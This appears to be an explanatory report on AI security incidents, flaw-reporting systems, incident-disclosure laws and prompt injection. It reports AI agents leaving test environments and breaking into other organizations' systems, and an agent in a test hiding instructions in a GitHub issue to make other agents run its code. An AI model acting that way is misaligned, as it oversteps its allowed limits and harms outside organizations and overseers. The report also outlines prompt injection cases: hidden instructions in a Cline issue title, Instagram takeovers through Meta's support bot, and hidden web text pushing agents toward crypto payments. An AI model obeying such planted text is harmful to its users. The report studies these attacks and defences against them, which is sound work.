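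HackerOne's older safe harbor, for traditional security research, dates from 2022. In May 2026 it covered 171 of 590 programs, or 29 percent, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). This count is rough, because it comes from the maker of an automated testing tool and includes only programs that its account could see. New programs get the older safe harbor by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version, so its adoption is likely to be slower unless HackerOne changes the default.

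Pwnkit also searched the programs' rules for words about automated tools. It classified 131 programs as banning these tools and two as explicitly allowing them. A keyword search will misread some rules, but the counts suggest that a tester who uses AI to look for flaws could break a program's rules without doing anything harmful.

### FLARE-AI and the problem of where to send a report

Even a well-protected tester has to know where to send a report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Many AI researchers didn't know that the developers' systems existed. Three systems accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one from MITRE had 53. Most systems collected the model's name but not its exact version or whether the person had used it through a website or another company's product.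 Developers said they needed those details to fix anything.

The team then consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The people who send reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. The result, FLARE-AI, is a free, open-source form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It begins with three questions:

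1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone use it maliciously?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which further questions appear. If the person answers yes to the third question, the form directs them to the proper authorities and does not accept a report, because possessing such material can be a crime even when it is kept as evidence. Only one of the 12 older systems gave any guidance on this.

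A finder can download the finished report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. By default the system keeps no copy, so it doesn't create the central store of flaws that a coordination center would need. The 2023 team, which had to contact OpenAI and the makers of several other models one by one, could have used FLARE-AI to send them all the same report at once.

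That convenience is also a risk, because someone who picks 20 recipients for a working jailbreak has started an embargo with 20 members, perhaps without realizing it, and some of them may make their reports public. For a serious flaw that affects several companies, reporting first to a coordinator such as CERT/CC still looks safer.

### Has any of this increased reporting?

Nobody has yet shown that any of these remedies has led people to report more AI flaws. The 2025 proposal is mostly a plan. HackerOne predicted better testing in its announcement but included no results. The FLARE-AI team had security researchers use early versions of its form to report flaws they had already found, and fixed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. This showed that the form was usable, but the researchers had agreed to file a report before they saw it. Longpre and colleagues leave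 the form's effect on reporting rates to future work.

Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up vendors' patches for ordinary software, and Piao and colleagues cite studies in which bounties increased the number of reports. The benefits may be smaller for AI, because those studies concern software flaws that a programmer can usually fix.

To test whether the safe harbor encourages reporting, researchers could compare the number of valid reports about AI flaws before and after a company adopts it, and set the change against similar companies that didn't adopt it. HackerOne already has most of the data. A simple count of all reports would no longer be enough, because AI tools have flooded vendors with reports whether or not the vendors offer legal protection. The comparison would miss people who report nothing because they fear losing their accounts,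 so someone would also have to ask researchers what they had found but not reported.

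## An intrusion OpenAI kept private and the reporting duties that followed

Thieves, unlike ethical hackers, don't report what they find, so the public usually has to rely on an AI company to announce a theft. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, which found out when the New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

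### What OpenAI lost and whom it told

The Times relied on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, according to The Star's reprint of the story, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker didn't get into the systems where the company keeps and builds its AI, and apparently got no training data, algorithms or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

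A theft of model weights would have been far worse. Still, a forum like this may record which ideas worked and which failed, which could save a competitor many expensive experiments. Outsiders haven't seen the posts, so they can't judge how much the hacker learned.

Executives told employees about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). The executives decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't contact the FBI or other law enforcement because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government and so posed no threat to national security, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*.

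OpenAI's reason for not calling the FBI is the weaker of the two. The FBI was best placed to check the company's belief about the hacker, because it can compare an intrusion with others it has investigated, which a company can't do from its own records. Even a lone hacker could have sold the material to a government later. OpenAI could also have told the FBI without telling the public.

Its silence toward the public is easier to defend, since there was nothing customers needed to do in response. But in July 2023 OpenAI and several other companies promised the White House that they would protect unreleased model weights. Anyone weighing that promise would have wanted to know that a hacker had got into OpenAI a few months earlier.

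Some employees worried that China or another adversary could also steal the company's technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to prevent such theft. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. OpenAI told TechRepublic that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

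The harm from such a theft depends on what the models can do. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had the company's latest technology. That view was reasonable at the time, but it would be much harder to defend for the models of 2026, which can find serious flaws in widely used software.

### Why the law allowed silence in 2023

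OpenAI probably broke no law by keeping the intrusion private. Most American states' data breach laws apply only when someone obtains personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number. Notes on how to build a language model aren't personal information. European data protection law defines personal data more broadly, so employees' names on forum posts might qualify, but a company doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

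The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it would matter to investors. It adopted that rule in July 2023, after the intrusion, and OpenAI wasn't publicly traded. Congress had passed a law in 2022 on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure, but the duty to report couldn't begin until CISA finished the detailed rules, which it was still writing when the Times published its story.

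### Four newer duties

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since written reporting rules that can apply to AI companies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices in general, and its reporting rules took effect in September 2026. The EU AI Act places a separate reporting duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes that duty in more detail. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier models", which both states define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

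| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident involving a covered model; the code includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of weights | "Without undue delay" under the act; 2 to 15 days under the code, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
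| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability in a product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | A national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Not the report, but the maker must inform affected users |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No; lawmakers get an anonymized yearly report from 2027 |
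| New York RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours | A new state office | No; lawmakers get an anonymized yearly report from 2028 |

Both states also set a 24-hour deadline for telling the police or another suitable authority when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Would any of them have caught the 2023 theft?

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a report of such a theft. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to its most tightly regulated group, and outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice that. But the act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the theft of forum posts had no such result. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers cybersecurity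 breaches, but it is concerned with incidents that involve a model, and this hacker never reached one. OpenAI could have argued that the code didn't apply, although a cautious company might have reported the theft anyway.

The Cyber Resilience Act would almost certainly not have covered the intrusion. The act deals with the safety of products that people use, and an internal forum isn't a product. It would probably have applied if the hacker had got into the systems OpenAI uses to build its apps and could have put malicious code into an update.

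The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two gaps here. It would not have applied to OpenAI unless the company had already begun training a model above the law's computing threshold, because GPT-4 used only about a fifth of the computing power required. Its definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out most thefts. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Catastrophic harm also counts, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law includes intangible property, so trade secrets could count toward the $1 billion, but the damage has to come from something a frontier model did, and here a person committed the theft.

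The rule on weights is hard to justify. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company might not have to report it to California until somebody got hurt. By then, the period when a warning would have been most useful to the state would have passed.

New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because the bill text published by the New York State Senate uses the same definitions. The reporting period does start sooner in one respect, since the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a company to report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, without waiting for a long investigation to end. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Large developers have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first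 penalty would cost them less than a day's revenue.

### What AI companies have disclosed since

AI companies have announced several security incidents since the Times story, usually without saying whether a law required it. The best known is Anthropic's November 2025 report on the spies who misused Claude Code. That month OpenAI also told customers that someone had broken into Mixpanel, which analyzed traffic on OpenAI's developer website, and had copied names, email addresses and approximate locations. The intruder did not breach OpenAI's own systems, and the stolen data was less sensitive than what most American breach laws cover. OpenAI seems to have disclosed this breach, unlike the one in 2023, because the data belonged to customers.

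In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale and train their own models on them. This was closer to a theft of secrets, and there was again nothing customers needed to do. But Anthropic had a reason to publicize the accusation because it supported the company's argument for tighter export controls, a benefit that disclosing an embarrassing break-in doesn't offer.

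In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. The companies would have found it hard to keep these intrusions secret because the victims were outsiders who could have gone public themselves, whereas the 2023 hacker's only victim was OpenAI.

### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests, which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed at a summit in Dublin in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had first looked at documents the companies disclosed voluntarily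 and found them insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organization based in the EU. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

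The AI Act may not apply to either incident, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Lawyers dispute the act's reach, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That reading would make the law much more useful, since a company's newest models do most of their work inside the company before release. But a court may hold the Commission to the exemption in the act's text.

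### Pressure to widen the state laws

SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's summer incident either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) explained that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the narrower coverage a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

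*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argued that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, the state published its own recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and the power to order a dangerous model shut down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California's choices may spread, since New York and Illinois have already passed similar laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

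A wider law could still miss a case like the 2023 theft if lawmakers think only of runaway agents. The simplest fix would be to require a report whenever someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Covering stolen design secrets is harder, because a company would have to decide which of thousands of internal messages matter. A workable test might be whether the material would substantially help someone build a comparable model. OpenAI might have had to report the 2023 theft under that test, depending on what was in the posts.

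### Telling a regulator without telling the public

A company can tell the public about an incident and still leave a regulator without the facts it needs, as the Commission found in October. The American state laws allow a company to inform the regulator without informing the public. California's reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the statute text published by Counsel Stack, and New York's have a similar exemption. Members of the public can file reports through California's portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but they can't read the reports companies file there.

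There are good reasons for some secrecy. A report written within 72 hours may describe a flaw that hasn't been fixed yet, and engineers will write more frankly if they don't expect their words to be published. A regulator can also use a confidential report to warn other companies about the same attacker. But customers and voters learn nothing from a confidential report, and they can't tell whether the regulator acted on it.

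The yearly reports will probably not make up for this. Both states require them to be anonymous and to omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Very few companies train models this large, so even a short description of an incident could identify the company, and officials may have to reduce it to little more than a number.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law to California's attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. It doesn't mention journalists, so the two people who told the Times about OpenAI could not have relied on it.

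Lawmakers could instead set a time limit on secrecy, as embargoes do for software vulnerabilities. The company would report to the regulator at once. After the repair, or after a fixed number of months, it would publish a short notice with the date of the incident and the kind of material taken. OpenAI could have published such a notice in 2023 without helping another attacker, since it had fixed the underlying problem.

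## Why serious failures are publicized less often than expected

The public may hear of so few serious failures because companies keep them private or never notice them. OpenAI's silence about its 2023 intrusion fits this explanation. Alternatively, serious failures may be rare because attackers leave most flaws alone. Flaws themselves are common. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by November 13, 2026. Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150.

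If attacks are rare, a quiet year is good news. If they are common but hidden, a quiet year says very little about safety.

### Attacks have to pay

Most internet users ignore a good deal of security advice and still get through the year unharmed. People would suffer far more harm if a system were literally only as strong as its weakest link, as security people like to say. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go*, explain why there is less harm by looking at the attacker's costs.

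A criminal who attacks a million strangers doesn't know which of them have a particular weakness, so he has to pay to try everyone but earns money only from the few who have it. The attack therefore has to be profitable on average. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a thief who guesses that people use their dog's name as a bank password. This would open some accounts, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the thief could steal from them.

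Suppose, for illustration, that it takes $2 of effort to learn someone's dog's name, one person in 100 uses that name as a password, and each theft brings in $100. Trying 100 people costs $200 and earns $100. The one careless dog owner is easy to rob, but the attack is unprofitable because the other 99 people have better passwords.

The argument depends on the cost of each attempt, which AI can reduce. If a program could find each name for 10 cents, the same 100 attempts would cost $10 and still earn $100. Some thefts are already this cheap. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six rented machines that took 53 decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud from a group of honeypots in six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thieves tried to use the credentials to run the cheapest AI model Amazon offered. The criminals who mined cryptocurrency on open Ray clusters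 also spent little effort on each victim.

Spies don't fit the argument well, because they can spend heavily on one target and don't need to make a profit.

### Where the 1.4 percent comes from

VulnCheck catalogs vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 additions in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the CVEs published in those months, down from 2.7 percent in late 2023. The share was still about 1.4 percent in November, according to Cornelißen.

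Some of the 495 were older flaws, so this only approximates the share of new flaws that attackers use. By another measure from VulnCheck (2026), attackers had exploited 1 percent of the CVEs of 2025 by the end of that year. That figure will rise, since evidence of exploitation often appears months or years later.

The fall from 2.7 percent doesn't mean that attackers are doing less. Compared with the previous six months, additions to the catalog grew by 10 percent, while published CVEs grew by 45 percent. The people behind Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, won't divide one count by the other, since the number of CVEs has risen partly because more organizations are allowed to issue them.

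Google's researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is about 18 a month, up from 11. A small share of flaws can do a lot of damage, because attackers can use one flaw against thousands of organizations. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31 percent of the data breaches in Verizon's 2026 study, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

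In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck drew on 79 sources that were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw. It also runs its own honeypots, where it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws, ten of them in AI products. Attackers who broke into the AI workflow program Langflow, for example, stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners.

Decoys work well for detecting criminals who scan the whole internet, but they usually miss someone who uses a flaw against a few chosen companies. They also can't record attacks on a product that nobody has set up as a decoy. The 1.4 percent is therefore a minimum.

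Whether attacks become known can depend on whether someone is watching for them, as with the medical records program OpenEMR. In November 2026, organizations published more than 100 CVEs for it, and VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries. Baines (2026) reported in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the first attacks came within a day and more than 1,000 followed over 23 days. None of the flaws was in CISA's catalog, so a hospital that relied on it would have had no sign that attackers were using them.

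Yet the decoys recorded attacks on only six of the new flaws, along with two older ones. Attackers apparently had little use for the rest, much as Florêncio and Herley would predict.

### When good-faith finders get there first

A flaw may also go unexploited because someone reported it and the vendor fixed it in time. Garrity examined 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI's help and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3 percent. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 CVEs from Anthropic's findings. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher concluded AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

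That may be right, but the 1.3 percent is weak evidence for it, because the rate for all flaws is almost the same and most of those were presumably also found by people who reported them. There is no comparison with flaws that attackers found first.

In the first half of 2026, 23 percent of newly cataloged flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day their CVE appeared, down from 29 percent in 2025. As far as anyone knows, the finder or vendor got to the rest before attackers did.

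Finding a flaw before attackers do helps only the users who update before attackers exploit it, and they have less time to do so than before. The median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, suggested to Greig that attackers may find it easier to study patches and announcements with AI than to look for new flaws. The median time that organizations take to install a patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable.

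### Break-ins that the victims missed

Unnoticed breaches are hard to study because their victims can't report them. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) explained that the industrial security company Dragos got around this by planting bait.

From July to November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, such as keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. No honest person had any reason to use them, so if someone did, Dragos could tell that they had read a prompt, and which one.

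Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the planted secrets exposed break-ins at three companies that run AI models for other businesses. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, thieves took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. The thieves almost certainly also copied requests from the companies' real customers.

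Some prompts leaked without any break-in. Resellers and a Chinese AI lab also used the bait, often even though the sender had chosen a setting that was supposed to stop providers from keeping anything.

This is strong evidence that AI companies can miss serious thefts, but it doesn't show how often they do. Even if providers normally noticed half of all break-ins, there would be a one in eight chance of their missing three in a row. Bait is also more likely to expose a break-in that lasts for weeks than one the victim stops on the first day. Dragos sells security products, which gives it a reason to publicize alarming results, but it tested the services directly and didn't rely on anyone's memory or honesty.

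Breaches that a company has noticed but not announced are harder to count. Researchers can survey security staff about them, but staff may not disclose them even anonymously. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys*, a paper in a book edited by Schneier, also warns that one or two large, unchecked answers can produce most of a survey's estimate of total losses.

Individual cases at least confirm that companies conceal some breaches and fail to detect others. OpenAI knew about its 2023 intrusion but did not make it public. A company with gaps in its Copilot audit log might never have learned that someone had read a file.

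### From 1,000 flaws to two announcements

A rough calculation shows how rarity and concealment combine. At VulnCheck's rate, attackers exploit about 14 of every 1,000 recorded flaws. If we assume for now that each of the 14 leads to an attack on one organization, that half of the victims notice, and that a third of those announce it, then seven victims notice and about two go public.

The half and the third are assumptions, and the result changes a lot if they are wrong:

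| Share of victims who notice | If 10% of them announce it | If a third announce it | If 90% announce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 4.2 | 11.3 |

Even in the most open case, only about 11 of the 1,000 flaws lead to a public announcement. In the original example, rarity reduces the number about 71-fold, from 1,000 to 14, and concealment reduces it another sixfold. Concealment would matter as much as rarity only if attackers were exploiting about 48 of the 1,000 flaws and the public still heard of only two. VulnCheck's rate gives 14, less than a third of that. The higher number is possible because decoys miss some attacks, but it would mean that security companies overlook most exploited flaws.

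The least realistic assumption is that each flaw has one victim. Under the same fractions, each victim has a one in six chance of both noticing and going public. If ten organizations are harmed by the same flaw and act independently, the chance that at least one goes public is about 84 percent, and the public hears about roughly 12 of the 14 flaws.

When criminals use a flaw against everyone they can reach, someone usually talks, so rarity seems a better explanation than concealment for the lack of public reports. Concealment is more plausible when attackers choose only a few targets. If someone steals an AI company's secrets, the company is the only victim and may have good reasons to say nothing.

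### The missing prompt injection disaster

In December 2025, Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, asked whether anyone would care about the problem before it caused serious economic harm. He raised the question in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), which recommends an essay of the same title by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specializes in such attacks.

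Rehberger took the phrase "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan, who used it for organizations that ignore a safety rule, see no harm result and come to treat the shortcut as normal. This pattern is one of the explanations for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rehberger sees companies doing the same with AI. They let a model act on text from strangers, this usually causes no problems, and they stop having a person check. In his view, they mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for good security.

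Willison predicted that coding agents would suffer a "challenger disaster" in security in 2026. By August he was still waiting for it and hoped to be wrong (*163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*). Several smaller attacks had occurred by then.

The clearest case involved Cline, a coding agent whose makers used Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub. The researcher Adnan Khan found that hidden instructions in a report's title could make Claude install a stranger's program. That program couldn't reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, but it could tamper with stored files used by a nightly release job that had those credentials. Khan reported this privately, but Cline failed to deal with it promptly. An unknown attacker then published a tampered version of Cline. It did much less damage than it could have, because it only installed another AI agent, OpenClaw.

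In another case, hackers took over well-known people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison thinks this barely counts as prompt injection, since the hackers just asked for what they wanted. Still, Meta made the mistake that Rehberger describes, giving a model too much authority to act on requests from strangers.

Other reports show that people are trying the method more widely:

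- The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.
- Criminals are developing tools for such attacks, according to Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.
- Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists prompt injection against AI agents among the main kinds of attack it recorded.
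- Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions, as a measure against abuse. It has said it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

In a July 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried this too, hiding instructions in a GitHub issue to get other coding agents to run its code. The institute said the attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm.

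### Have the models become safe enough?

One reason serious prompt injection failures are rare is that the attack has become difficult. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios against Claude Code in "auto mode", in which a second model decides whether each action is safe. All 720 attempts failed against the three newest Claude models. Separately, Fernando Irarrázaval publicly challenged people to email his AI assistant and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder.

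Anthropic also has evidence against the charge that companies are dropping human checks out of complacency. It gave 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command to approve while they worked, and only 13.6 percent refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of these commands. If people approve almost everything, replacing them with a better filter is an improvement, even though the filter still misses some dangerous commands.

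The test results don't rule out a real danger, however. Zero successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. An attacker who could send a million messages cheaply might then succeed up to about 4,000 times, which might well be profitable by Florêncio and Herley's reasoning. Real attackers can also invent methods that weren't among the 72 scenarios.

Rehberger did so within weeks. He reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that used a downloaded archive containing a malicious program and worked about 80 percent of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A reader pointed out that this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because Claude hadn't followed any hidden instructions. The distinction matters for judging Anthropic's test, but it doesn't reduce the harm to someone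 whose computer is taken over.

Successful prompt injections may also be harder to notice than other attacks. The agent uses permissions that its owner gave it, so the theft can look like ordinary work. If Clerk sent a stranger the salary file, its records would contain a routine lookup and a routine reply. A lack of known disasters is therefore weaker evidence of safety for agents than for a web server, where investigators know what a break-in looks like. Rehberger, like David C and Guan, would limit what agents can reach, which makes sense whether attacks are rare or just unnoticed.

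### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could get a much better answer by using Dragos's method on a random sample of companies. With permission, they could place fake credentials in files that each company's AI agents can read. If attacks are rare, few of the credentials would be used, but if attacks are common and hidden, many would be used and most of the companies would not have noticed. In the second case, researchers could also replace the assumed half in the calculation with a measured figure.

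Researchers could also estimate the total number of exploited flaws by comparing two independent lists of them. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Garrity's numbers allow a crude estimate. CISA's catalog contained only 12 of the 61 flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoys. If those 61 were typical of all exploited flaws, CISA would list about one in five. They probably aren't typical, since decoys attract attackers who scan the whole internet, but more lists from different kinds of observer would improve the estimate.

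The new reporting laws may help most in estimating how often companies announce failures. Regulators in Europe and California can now receive confidential reports of some incidents. Each year, they could publish how many incidents they confirmed and how many of those the companies had also made public, without naming anyone. The share made public would replace the assumed one third, at least for the incidents the laws cover.

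Police sometimes seize a criminal group's servers, which may contain a list of its victims. Investigators could ask each victim whether it had noticed the attack and check whether it had told the public. This survey would cover only one group's victims, but it would include companies that had never intended to disclose the attack.
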